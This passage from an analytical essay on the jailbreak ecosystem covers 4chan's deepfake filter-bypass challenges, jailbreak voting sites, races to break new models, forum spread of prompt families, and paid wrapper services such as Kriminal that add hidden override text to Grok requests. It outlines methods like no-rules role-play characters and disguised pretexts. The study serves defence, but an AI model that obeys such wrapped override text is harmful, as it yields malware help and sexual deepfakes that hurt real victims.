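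Much of this activity involves no jailbreak. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on 4chan and found that open-weight models had produced most of them. The people who make this material want forbidden content and will use any tool that produces it. Of the people targeted, 55.8 percent were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research.

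The comments that Medeiros and colleagues studied give a different impression, since requests for pictures of celebrities outnumbered requests for pictures of private individuals by 32 to 1. But the researchers labelled only the text, and someone who uploads a photograph doesn't have to say who is in it.

Would-be criminals also tend to look for ready-made tools. Hughes and colleagues describe people regularly asking on cybercrime forums for free access to "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards, though there was no significant evidence that beginners benefited much from these chatbots. More experienced members often mocked people who posted their attempts to build criminal tools with AI.

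### Five kinds of participant

This evidence suggests five kinds of participant, although nobody seems to have counted how many people belong to each. They better describe what someone is doing at a particular time than a fixed type of person, because someone who starts out curious may later sell what they find. The table matches each kind with one of the five strategies of situational crime prevention. The matches are inferences from people's apparent motives and from criminological theory, and none of these studies tested how people respond to the measures.

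| Participant | Main aim | Strategy that should matter most | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Solving the puzzle and getting credit for it | Remove excuses, by offering an authorised outlet | Fairly low |
| Researcher | Knowledge, pay or publication | Remove excuses, by setting rules on disclosure | Moderate |
| User who wants one blocked output | The output | Increase the effort; if the request is harmless, reduce provocations | Moderate |
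| Ideologue | Propaganda | Increase the risks | Low |
| Seller | Money | Reduce the rewards | Moderate |

Explorers matter mainly because other people can use the methods they publish. A harder safeguard may only attract them, so it makes more sense to give them a legitimate place to submit their finds, much as a council provides litter bins. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed already wanted developers to fix the weaknesses they found, and one hoped to be hired to do it. Others mainly wanted an audience, so an outlet that required them to keep their finds secret would have little appeal.

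Researchers also look for bypasses, but they have employers and professional reputations to protect, so they are more likely to follow a clear rule about what to publish and when. Yu and colleagues released their collection of prompts so that others could study it, but Creo and colleagues warn that ordinary users may copy sophisticated attacks from academic papers. Rules could probably change what researchers publish, but it is much less certain that this would reduce misuse, because communities find plenty of methods without researchers' help.

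Someone who wants a single blocked output has no particular interest in jailbreaking itself and may give up after a failure or two. Copying a method is quick, so the extra effort has to come when they use it, for instance from an output filter. If the request was harmless, like the gory scene, the provider would do better to stop refusing it, which would remove one reason to visit a forum. Extra effort is less likely to deter people who want sexual images, since open-weight models and guides to using them are easy to find.

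Ideologues are already willing to make repeated attempts, and a group can share the extra work. They seem more worried about being identified. Molas and Lopes found users who altered image files to make them harder to trace, and suggest that some may avoid paid services because they don't want to give credit card details. This points towards increasing the risk of identification, but the same posts show people adapting to that risk, and the posts are a small and selective sample.

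Sellers should be the most sensitive to money. Molas and Lopes saw prices from $2 a post to $25 for five minutes' work making far-right content. A bypass that stops working within days is hard to sell, and so is a product that customers can't easily pay for. But the researchers in these studies didn't interview sellers, so this inference depends mostly on the assumption that sellers would stop if they weren't making money. Making bypasses harder to find could even help sellers at first, because people who can no longer get a free method may be willing to buy one.

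## How challenges, votes and reputation make bypassing a game

Unlike sellers, who want money, explorers who give bypasses away get only enjoyment and credit. A community can give them more of both by turning the search into a game. Designers call this gamification, which means adding parts of a game to an activity that isn't one. The parts that matter most here are a goal, rules for reaching it, feedback on each try, a score and an audience.

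An AI model supplies some elements of a game without a community. A refusal gives the user something to overcome, the user can respond only by sending another request, and the next answer shows within seconds whether it worked. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) quotes Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, as saying that getting past a refusal felt "like you just unlocked that next level". A community mainly adds a score and an audience, though it can also set goals that its members might not have chosen alone.

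### The 4chan challenges

In early 2024 Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found a game like this on 4chan. According to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024), users had competed daily for weeks to find wording that would get past the filters of commercial image generators. The goal was to produce sexual images of famous women, such as singers and politicians.

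The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) describes one thread in some detail. The thread targeted OpenAI's DALL-E and two Microsoft products, Designer and Bing Image Creator. The instructions were to share "tips and tricks to find new ways to bypass filters", followed by "Good luck, be creative." 4chan's rules did not specifically prohibit sexual AI images of real adults, so players had little to fear from its moderators.

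Players got feedback from the image generators and from each other. One user came close and complained that the prompt had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of nude. Others received compliments ("beautiful gen anon") and requests for their prompts. Players had to show their pictures to get credit, which led to these requests and gave them a reason to share methods they could have kept to themselves.

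These 4chan contests apparently had no points or rankings, and a few words of approval seem to have been enough to motivate players. Most were anonymous, so praise for a picture did little for their lasting reputations. Experts told The New York Times that people who share unsavoury material through games want cachet and a feeling of belonging. They compared the challenges to a hunt for election fraud before the 2022 US midterms, in which groups on Telegram, WhatsApp and Truth Social awarded points or honorary titles for supposed evidence.

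The first sexual AI image of Taylor Swift appeared in the thread on 6 January 2024. A website for sexualised pictures of celebrities posted the images on 15 January, according to the Daily Mail. They appeared on Telegram about two days later and on X the day after that, then spread widely in the last week of the month. One post on X got more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in the roughly 17 hours before it was removed, according to figures from The Verge in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days.

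These dates support Graphika's conclusion that the images probably came from 4chan, although somebody could have shared them privately before 6 January. It is less clear which filter failed. In CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*, OpenAI denies that anyone made the explicit images with ChatGPT or its programming interface. That denial does not rule out Microsoft Designer, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Microsoft said it was still investigating and had strengthened its safeguards.

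Cristina López G., then a senior analyst at Graphika, said Swift was not even the most frequent target in this community. She said the players were motivated by the "challenge" of getting around safeguards and saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". Open-weight image models were already available in January 2024, so people who only wanted the pictures didn't need to get past Microsoft's filters. The players' choice of Microsoft's tools therefore suggests that some of them enjoyed beating the filters. But the tools were also free, ran in a browser and made good pictures, which were reasons enough to use them. We can't tell from this choice how many players would have used an unrestricted tool if it had been as convenient.

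### JailbreakChat's votes

JailbreakChat had something closer to a scoreboard. Users voted on one another's prompts, and the site ranked them by net votes (votes for minus votes against), with the highest at the top. Albert created the site and stocked it with prompts from Reddit and other forums, as well as some of Albert's own.

*JailbreaksOverTime* treats net votes as a signal of a prompt's cumulative success, but the signal is rough. A prompt with 500 votes for and 450 against has the same score as one with 55 for and 5 against, although 53 percent of voters approved of the first and 92 percent of the second. The ranking also favours older prompts. Suppose a prompt gains 300 net votes in the spring, the provider blocks it, and it then loses two votes a day. A month later it still has 240, far more than a new method that works but has only 40.

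A visitor who wanted a prompt that worked that day would have done better to look at which ones were gaining votes. To build realistic test data, *JailbreaksOverTime* assumed that experienced users do this and that novices choose prompts in proportion to their total votes. This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not observe how people chose.

Net votes can't show how many people tried a prompt, on which model or with what request. Someone who got an obscene poem and someone who got usable instructions for a weapon would each have added one vote. Prompts at the top of the page were the easiest to find, so their position probably attracted more votes. Yu and colleagues found that a prompt without negative votes could still fail most of the time.

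It is also hard to tell whether the ranking encouraged anyone to search for new prompts. Scores were attached to prompts rather than to their writers, and because Albert copied prompts from elsewhere, the person who wrote a popular one may never have visited the site. Votes also saved copiers from trying methods that didn't work, much as product ratings help shoppers, so voting alone doesn't show that people treated bypassing as a game.

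The audience may have been a stronger reward. Albert's newsletter had several thousand followers within about two months, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts on Twitter. Brockman added that OpenAI was considering a bounty programme.

### Races to break a new model

Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz in 2023 that jailbreaking would be "sort of a race", as updates stopped old methods from working and people found new ones. The release of a new model gives this race a public starting time. The score is the number of hours until somebody breaks the model, and anyone following the launch can watch. Only one person can be first, so anyone who finds a bypass has good reason to announce it quickly.

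The best-known jailbreaker who races to bypass new AI models uses the pseudonyms Pliny the Liberator and Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. Pliny posted a working bypass on X at 2:29 that afternoon, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024). Pliny described finding a new jailbreak as a "personal victory" over all the researchers and resources on the other side. Pliny had also started a community on the chat service Discord, where the first members set one another challenges and invented games for practising attacks.

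The companies' reactions may have added to the appeal. Pliny said that people from AI companies had been in touch and were "quite impressed", and that providers had sent warnings but never a ban. Pliny also did some paid work testing models, and for someone who does that work, winning with a fast, public bypass also advertises their skill.

A race rewards whoever announces a win first, and the players and the provider may disagree about what counts as a win. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described using several AI agents to prompt the model and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

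Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available in public sources. Requests to Fable 5 in sensitive areas are passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which might be where the other answers came from. Anthropic also said that Pliny had got the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, a weakness of nearly all language models, but that its strongest protection comes from separate filters that a jailbreak would also have to defeat.

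Pliny counted answers that the model was supposed to refuse as jailbreaks, while Anthropic counted meaningful help with something very dangerous. If refusal training is a safeguard, getting past it is a jailbreak, though possibly a harmless one. Three weeks after the release, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) came closer to this usage, calling the jailbreaks reported so far minor and saying that nobody had yet discovered a universal one.

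Sources also disagree about what the post achieved. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. 0DIN, a company that runs bounties for flaws in AI models, names Pliny's post as the immediate cause in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*. Anthropic says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a different way around the safeguards. Anthropic dealt with the government directly, so its account is more likely to be right. But players who believe 0DIN's account may conclude that one post can take a leading model off the market, which is a far bigger reward than any forum could offer.

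### Does a new restriction become a new level?

López G.'s remark about obstacles implies that a new restriction can attract some of the people it is meant to stop. Wortley similarly warns that a conspicuous barrier may spur on a committed offender. If this is right, a provider that blocks a popular method should see more attempts afterwards.

More attempts would be weak evidence, however, because people who only want the output also try more often when each try is less likely to work. Suppose 100 people each try up to three times and stop when they succeed. If each try has a 50 percent chance of working, they make about 175 attempts and about 88 people succeed. If a patch cuts the chance to 10 percent, they make about 271 attempts and only about 27 people succeed. Attempts rise by 55 percent, even though nobody has become keener and the patch has prevented most of the misuse.

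It would be stronger evidence that people treat bypassing as a game if more of them tried after a new filter was added, or if people who already had the output came back to beat it. A provider could check its own records for both and compare them with records for a similar model it had left unchanged. It would also be a sign if people chose a well-defended model when an easier one would give them the same output.

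The public evidence is much thinner than this. Graphika's analysis rests on what people wrote in the threads, and the press reports on it give no count of players before and after Microsoft strengthened its safeguards. Bloomberg reports that 4chan users were still requesting fake images of Swift on 30 January, so the scandal had not ended demand, but this doesn't show that demand had increased. On JailbreakChat, one prompt after another became popular during 2023. A race would produce that pattern, but so would a steady number of people replacing methods that had stopped working.

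Pliny's own account supports the claim most directly. Pliny said to VentureBeat that being told not to do something was sure to "light a fire in my belly". But Pliny listed GPT-4o among the easiest models to break, and named Claude Opus as a favourite because its answers were creative and funny, so difficulty can't be the only attraction. A new model brings publicity and new abilities, and people might rush to break it even if its safeguards were no stronger than the last model's.

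Restrictions can also make the game too hard for many players. When 0DIN tried known jailbreaks on three Claude models, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because the suspension of Fable 5 interrupted the testing. Even so, someone who relies on other people's old methods probably has far fewer working ones than before. Experts may enjoy the harder problem, while casual players may give up. 0DIN counted methods, not people, so its figures can't show whether either happened.

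Some evidence suggests that the claim may not hold for people who want a particular output. In *Abusing Athletes*, López G. (2026) examined sexual images of five athletes that 4chan users made and shared during the 2026 Winter Olympics. Users on these boards had once competed to get past mainstream tools' filters, but they were now running image models on their own computers, with small add-on files that helped a model reproduce a particular woman's appearance. López G. links the change to tighter restrictions on mainstream models and easier access to other tools.

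If these users had mainly enjoyed beating the filters, the stronger filters should have kept them trying. Some evidently preferred to avoid them. The posters are anonymous, so they may not be the same people as in 2024, and a study of five targets can't show how many others were still attacking commercial tools. But this is what one would expect from people who wanted the picture and did not much care how they got it.

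This fits the simple model of choice, in which a harder safeguard can attract only people who enjoy looking for a way around it, and presumably only while they still think they can find one. The claim that restrictions become new levels of a game is therefore plausible for explorers, based on what a few of them say, but doubtful for most other people.

A few keen explorers may still be enough to undo a patch's effect. Suppose a patch makes 90 out of 100 users give up but inspires one explorer to spend a weekend finding a new method. If the explorer posts the method to win approval, most of the 90 can resume bypassing the safeguard within minutes of reading the post.

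## How methods spread and become paid services

How soon those users read the post depends on where the explorer puts it. Anyone can find a method posted on a popular public website, but one shared in a small Discord channel may stay there for months. The most detailed measurements of how jailbreaks spread come from 2023, ChatGPT's first full year.

### The first year of shared jailbreaks

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. They drew on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by users' tags. Jailbreaks make up 9.3 percent of the collection, but this isn't their share of all the prompts people were sharing, because every prompt it includes from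 r/ChatGPT, the largest of the Reddit forums, is a jailbreak.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 (78.7 percent) did so only once. Another 28 accounts (3.5 percent) kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They averaged nine prompts each and supplied about 18 percent of the jailbreaks. The busiest account, on Discord, shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

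Shen and colleagues conclude that most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Posting only once is weak evidence that someone is an amateur, because a skilled person might post one good method and leave, or use several names. The counts also cover only people who posted, so they leave out even daily readers who used the methods they found.

Many of the methods worked well at the time. Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the prompts with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. On GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate was 68.5 percent, and 15 prompts exceeded 95 percent. Five of those also exceeded 95 percent on GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which the models often answered without any jailbreak, so the success rates overstate the prompts' effect.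 An OpenAI update in November 2023 made most of the prompts far less effective.

### Families of similar prompts

Many jailbreaks were variants of one another. To sort them, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by edit distance, the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Turning "burglar" into "burger" takes two edits. A common scale divides the edits by the length of the longer text, which gives these two words a difference of 2/7 and a similarity of 0.71. Shen and colleagues linked all pairs of prompts with a similarity above 0.5, then ran a standard algorithm that divides a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them.

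The result was 131 groups. The paper calls them "communities", but "families" is less confusing because they consist of texts rather than people. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts. In these small families, an average of two accounts shared the prompts on two sources over 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapt a prompt that works, while one that attracts little interest soon disappears. This is probably right, but the comparison can't establish it, because a family of 40 prompts has more chances than a family of three to turn up on another site or on a later day, whether or not its prompts work better. Edit distance also puts a translated or thoroughly reworded prompt in a different family, even if the idea is the same.

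The earliest large family of jailbreak prompts asked ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. Its first prompt appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. No new variants appeared after October, possibly because OpenAI kept blocking them.

### From Discord and Reddit to websites

Families usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared anywhere in the collection. If people had already been sharing a method in private messages, it took longer than the measured delay to reach the public.

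Some Discord users slowed the spread on purpose. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments in which members asked others not to post the prompts in public, where the provider might notice them. The last prompt from this family dates from 9 September 2023, 17 days after the family reached Reddit. Publicity may have ended the prompts' usefulness, but this is a single case, and five families that spread more openly lasted more than 250 days.

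For a while in 2023, a method could be widely known and still work. Hughes and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, working methods for mainstream models on cybercrime forums usually lasted between a few days and a week. People who expect a method to stop working that quickly have more reason to keep it private, or to sell it while it works.

Until August 2023, Discord and Reddit supplied at least 62 percent of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than three quarters. Shen and colleagues see this as a change in people's habits, but by then FlowGPT was the only one of the three websites still adding jailbreaks to the collection, so the shift may show little more than that site's popularity.

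FlowGPT did offer something new, however, because its users packaged a jailbreak with a model and released the two as a kind of service, which others then promoted on forums. Visitors no longer had to copy a prompt into another company's chatbot.

### Where methods appeared in 2025

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) repeated part of this work between January and May 2025. They used software to search Reddit, Discord, GitHub (a site for sharing code), Twitter and security forums for jailbreaks, and found 352 candidates. After discarding damaged files and near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts, none from Twitter. The table compares the two collections, leaving out two prompts that Shen and colleagues took from an existing dataset.

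| Platform | Jailbreaks, 2022–2023 | Jailbreaks, 2025 | Success rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 469 (33%) | 85 (43%) | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 425 (30%) | 62 (31%) | 2.1% |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 509 (36%) | Not covered | – |
| GitHub | Not covered | 36 (18%) | 1.3% |
| Security forums | Not covered | 15 (8%) | 1.7% |

Gasmi and colleagues say jailbreaks start on Discord and then move to slower, more formal platforms. Their data can't show this because they collected the prompts only once and didn't follow any of them between platforms. Their diagram of a jailbreak moving between platforms is a hypothetical example. Each platform's share of prompts also depends heavily on where each team looked. Gasmi and colleagues didn't cover sites like FlowGPT, which had been the largest source at the end of 2023. Among prompts from Discord and Reddit alone, Discord's share rose only slightly,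 from 52 percent in the first collection to 58 percent in the second.

Across nine commercial models, the prompts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, ranging from 0.6 percent on GPT-4.5 to 4.1 percent on Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are lower than those from 2023, but differences in testing may explain part of the gap. Gasmi and colleagues tested each prompt in 71 altered versions, for instance translated or written in code, and many of these changes could have spoiled a prompt that worked. Shen and colleagues tested prompts as people wrote them and took them from the most popular families. *PrompTrend* also reports a separate analysis with success rates of 11 percent for lower-scoring prompts and 17 percent for higher-scoring ones, without explaining how these fit with the 2 percent.

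Even so, the average public jailbreak probably worked much less often in 2025 than in 2023, since members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied complained of the same decline. But the average matters less to someone copying a method, because they need only one that works. Gasmi and colleagues also covered only public discussions in English, so they would have missed any better methods that people kept to themselves.

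### Why some methods catch on

People adopt some available methods and ignore others. The theory of diffusion of innovations, which the sociologist Everett Rogers developed in the early 1960s, describes how a new idea or practice spreads through a group. People learn that it exists, form an opinion of it and decide whether to adopt it. Adopters then use it and either keep it or give it up. A few innovators go first, and most others wait to hear from people they trust. If the innovation succeeds, the number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, and finally levelling off.

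Rogers held that people adopt an innovation sooner if they think it is better than what they already use (relative advantage), fits their needs and values (compatibility), is simple to understand, can be tried before committing (trialability), and lets them see how it works out for others (observability).

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, used the theory to study cybercriminals. They searched a database belonging to Flare Systems, the threat intelligence company where Paquette works, for discussions from January to July 2025 about AI and its malicious uses. The search returned 12,707 threads. After reading summaries, they kept 163 conversations from 21 forums, with 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors. They left out everything about sexual images, so their results don't apply to the groups that make them.

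They then coded the conversations by hand. The most frequent theme was the criminal use of ordinary commercial AI, which accounted for 24.4 percent of all the codes they assigned. About half of this concerned jailbreaks. Three of Rogers's five attributes, relative advantage, trialability and observability, explain much of what Dupont and colleagues found, although they don't sort their findings by Rogers's attributes.

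A jailbreak's relative advantage depends on the alternatives. Forum members liked open-weight models because they had fewer restrictions and no company could watch what users did with them. Many also thought these models were much weaker than ChatGPT or Claude. One member said a model on a home computer would never have even 1 percent of the speed, power and depth of a commercial one. People who believe this have a reason to jailbreak commercial models, but that reason will weaken if open-weight models catch up.

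A free jailbreak is much easier to try than a paid tool. Someone can paste in a posted method and know within a minute whether it works, risking a refusal and perhaps a warning. To try a criminal chatbot, they may first have to send cryptocurrency to an anonymous stranger on a forum where scams are common. This may help explain the many requests for free access to Dark AI.

The best evidence on observability comes from Tensor Trust, a game in which each player protected a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model. Players tried to get into each other's accounts by sending the model text meant to override those instructions. After every attack, the account's owner could read the full text and see whether it had worked. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. They compared each attack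 a player received with attacks that similar players received at the same moment but that player did not.

Within a week, players had reused 10.0 percent of the attacks that broke their own defence, compared with 0.03 percent of the matched attacks they hadn't received. Chen and colleagues also looked at near-misses, in which the model began with the winning phrase but added other words, so the game counted the attack as a failure. Players reused these about as rarely as ordinary failures, so they seem to have copied attacks because they worked rather than because they looked promising. Most of the copying came from players who were already active attackers, so seeing a successful attack did little to turn newcomers into attackers.

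Stealing was allowed in the game and earned money, so the results can't show how many people would copy a method to commit a crime. The game also used models from 2023. But comparing attacks that players received with attacks they didn't receive gives much stronger evidence than counting votes for a popular prompt, because it separates the effect of seeing a method succeed from the effect of being around when it is in fashion. The comparison suggests that a forum post showing that a method worked will spread it far more effectively than a post that only describes it.

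The same information helped the defenders. Of the players who returned within a week of a break-in, 78 percent changed their defences. Similar attacks then succeeded against them 24.5 percentage points less often, relative to other players. The Discord users therefore had reason to ask for secrecy, since a public demonstration attracts copiers and shows the provider a weakness to repair.

### Doubts on the cybercrime forums

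Success is harder to observe in crime than in the game. A pasted answer shows only that the model complied, not that the malware ran or that anyone believed the phishing email. People who make money from a technique have little reason to publish the details. Dupont and colleagues warn that forum members may have shared common knowledge and withheld the most valuable parts.

Doubts made up 17.6 percent of the codes. Half of these were about whether AI was useful. Members said that it wrote faulty code and couldn't handle complex tasks, and one compared relying on it to "handing a toddler a power tool". Others complained that AI-written posts were filling the forums with rubbish, which makes it harder to find a method worth trying.

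Members also worried about getting caught. Experienced members warned that AI companies recorded conversations and cooperated with the police. They were equally suspicious of criminal AI services, which might be police traps or contain hidden code that sent stolen data to the seller. A few members rejected AI altogether as a crutch for people without talent.

Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. They propose the term "change retardants" for things that slow adoption, such as contradictory information, fear of betrayal and well-known failures. Drawing on theory, they suggest that the police could add to these by discrediting sellers or flooding markets with fake products, but they didn't test this.

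Their sample has other weaknesses. A search tool built on a language model chose the first 12,707 threads and may have missed threads that used slang. Some posters were probably security analysts posing as criminals, but how many is unknown. 163 conversations over seven months are also too few to draw an adoption curve, which requires knowing how many people started using AI and when.

Hughes and colleagues covered a much longer period. They selected 97,895 threads about AI from November 2022 to December 2025, sorted them by topic with software and read 3,203 of them for themes. Talk of Dark AI had been declining since early 2024, and discussion of how to jailbreak mainstream models had largely replaced it. As those jailbreaks became harder to find, members turned to well-known methods for open-weight models, where no provider can block those methods.

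Both studies found that offenders mostly wanted mainstream models, that few got much from custom criminal ones, and that many were sceptical. Both also found that adoption didn't follow the theory's orderly sequence of stages. Their agreement strengthens these findings somewhat because the studies used different methods to select threads, but they are not fully independent. Both relied on cybercrime forum posts, partly from the same months, so both would miss anyone who used AI successfully and kept quiet about it.

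Two studies differ somewhat on the market for criminal AI. Dupont and colleagues found that it was the second most frequent theme and counted 27 products in 50 threads, while Hughes and colleagues saw interest fading. Both findings can be true if sellers keep launching tools that few people want, which might also explain why 21 of the 27 products came up only once or twice.

People can keep using a method after they stop discussing it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that discussion of AI-written web articles declined because the technique had matured and people no longer needed advice. The same could be true of Dark AI, but then one would expect some satisfied customers, and the researchers found no significant evidence of any.

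### Selling the method inside a product

The simplest way for a seller to spare customers from using a jailbreak themselves is to sell them the output. In a 2023 post that Hughes and colleagues reproduce, someone offered to make fake nude images at $1 for one or $8 for ten, and the buyer needed no knowledge of AI. Hughes and colleagues suggest that researchers could track such prices over time to see how well safeguards are working, since images that anyone can make for free are hard to sell.

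A more flexible product is a wrapper, which is a website or program that adds a hidden jailbreak to the customer's request and passes it to another company's model. The customer sees what looks like an unrestricted chatbot. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes one that appeared on the cybercrime site BreachForums in February 2025 and seemed to be built around xAI's model Grok. Other services run on open-weight models and don't need a jailbreak.

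A case from 2026 shows how a free method can lead to a product. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows a Russian-speaking user called Trim. In March, Trim joined a Russian-language cybercrime forum and posted a detailed guide to six ways of getting Claude Opus to help with malware, mostly through false pretexts and disguised requests. (Maor dates the post to 13 March, but *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 31 March.) Trim also told readers where to buy black-market access to Claude for $4, and said openly that the guide was meant to earn the forum's trust. Another member replied in technical detail that the methods worked.

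On 21 June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a program that looks for weaknesses in websites. It combined Claude Opus 4.8, working under altered instructions, with a second model and 14 ordinary scanning tools. Trim said it could examine a site and produce a report in under ten minutes, and that a customer would only have to enter the site's address.

Rogers's attributes fit this case well. The guide let others see that Trim's methods worked (observability), and free access let the first 50 testers try the product without paying (trialability). Giving the methods away in March therefore served as advertising. The same person acted first like an explorer, publishing finds for credit, and then as a seller.

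Maor calls the product commercial and sees it as the start of a wider trend, but the account doesn't fully support either claim. In June, Trim was giving away access and looking for partners to help make money from it, and Maor reports no paying customers or victims. The claims about speed and quality are Trim's own. Maor also works for Cato Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. Still, the case shows that one person with cheap access to a leading model could get from a tutorial to a working product, or at least an advertised one, in about three months.

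Kriminal was already charging customers when the security firm ThreatDown investigated it in August 2026. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes it as an ordinary public website that anyone can find with Google. Subscriptions cost $12.99 to $99 a month, payable in cryptocurrency, for roughly 200 to 1,800 messages. The service advertised help with writing attack code and building false identities, and its operators insisted that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

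ThreatDown found that the website's own code named xAI as the main supplier of the chatbot's answers and listed several versions of Grok. The site also offered Claude for long documents, but did not show how its operators got access to it. When the researchers asked the chatbot for its instructions, it printed the text that it added to every request to override the model's safeguards.

The chatbot also identified itself as Grok. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the chatbot's answers as independent confirmation, but ThreatDown is rightly more careful, because the operators could make the chatbot say anything. The chatbot called itself Grok 4, but the code, which is stronger evidence, listed only versions of Grok 3.

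A wrapper removes three steps from the customer's crime script, because the operator finds a community, copies a method and tests it once on behalf of every customer. The customer doesn't need an account with xAI either, so xAI can ban only the operator. But the customer has to trust the operator, who can read every request and may disappear with the money.

Selling access also means someone is paid to replace methods that stop working. As an invented example, suppose a new method takes 20 hours to find, the operator values an hour at $50, and each method lasts a week. Replacing methods then costs $1,000 a week in the operator's time. A $12.99 monthly subscription brings in about $3 a week, so the service needs about 333 subscribers to break even, before paying for the model or anything else. If each method lasts four weeks, it needs about 83.

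ThreatDown argues that wrappers are hard to shut down because each supplier sees only part of the business. The payment company doesn't see what customers are buying, and the hosting company doesn't know what the traffic is for. xAI sees more because it receives the requests themselves. Each contains the same hidden block of text, which should make the requests fairly easy to recognise, although the operators could change the text or switch to another model. ThreatDown doesn't report whether xAI took any action.

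A wrapper makes it easy to get an answer, but the customer still has to act on that answer, which may be why beginners gained so little from earlier Dark AI chatbots. A program like Trim's could help beginners more, since it is meant to carry out a whole task and deliver a finished report. Kriminal claimed on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages, but nobody outside the service has confirmed these numbers. If they are accurate, the average user had sent about eight messages, which doesn't suggest heavy use.

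## Making bypasses harder to find and quicker to expire

Services like Kriminal and members of free forums need a new method whenever an old one stops working. An AI provider can make methods harder to discover in the first place, so that fewer people find one to share, or shorten the time a shared method works, so that fewer people copy it. Published tests of safeguards mostly measure how hard a method is to discover. How long a method lasts has had less attention, although people who copy methods probably far outnumber those who discover them.

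### How much a shorter lifetime prevents

Suppose 50 new people, an invented figure, start using a shared method every day. If the method lasts 240 days, 12,000 people use it, compared with 350 if it lasts 7 days, a fall of 97 percent. The 240-day lifetime is based on one of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested in 2023, and the 7-day lifetime is based on what Hughes and colleagues found on cybercrime forums in late 2024.

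The calculation assumes that new users arrive at a steady rate and that the method works for everyone, then fails for everyone on the same day. Real methods often spread slowly at first, in which case ending them early prevents even more. In 2023, a family of similar prompts took an average of 23 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites, so a method that lasted a week would usually have failed before it got there. But a method that makes the news might get most of its users in the first few days.

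The calculation also assumes that nobody finds a replacement, which is unrealistic for a busy forum. Suppose the community always finds another method, but only after a gap in which nothing works and anyone who turns up goes away. If each method lasts L days and each gap lasts G days, a working method is available for L/(L + G) of the time. The table shows roughly how many people would use one in a year, still at 50 a day.

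| | 1-day gap | 20-day gap | 40-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each method lasts 240 days | 18,200 | 16,800 | 15,600 |
| Each method lasts 7 days | 16,000 | 4,700 | 2,700 |

Cutting a method's lifetime from 240 days to a week reduces use by 72 percent if explorers need 20 days to find the next one, but by only 12 percent if they need a day. Doubling the search time from 20 days to 40 reduces use by 7 percent when methods last 240 days, and by 43 percent when they last a week. A provider therefore needs to make methods both harder to find and quicker to expire. Even then it may gain less than the table implies, because members can keep several methods in reserve and start looking before the current one fails.

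### Retraining a filter on new attacks

To shorten a method's life, a provider has to notice and block both the method and the variants that members will try next. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71 percent of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested dropped to a success rate below 10 percent, but small changes in wording restored much of their effectiveness.

A provider can train the model itself to refuse new attacks, but retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusals may lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. A small separate filter is much easier to update. *JailbreaksOverTime* tests a way of updating one every week without paying people to label each new prompt:

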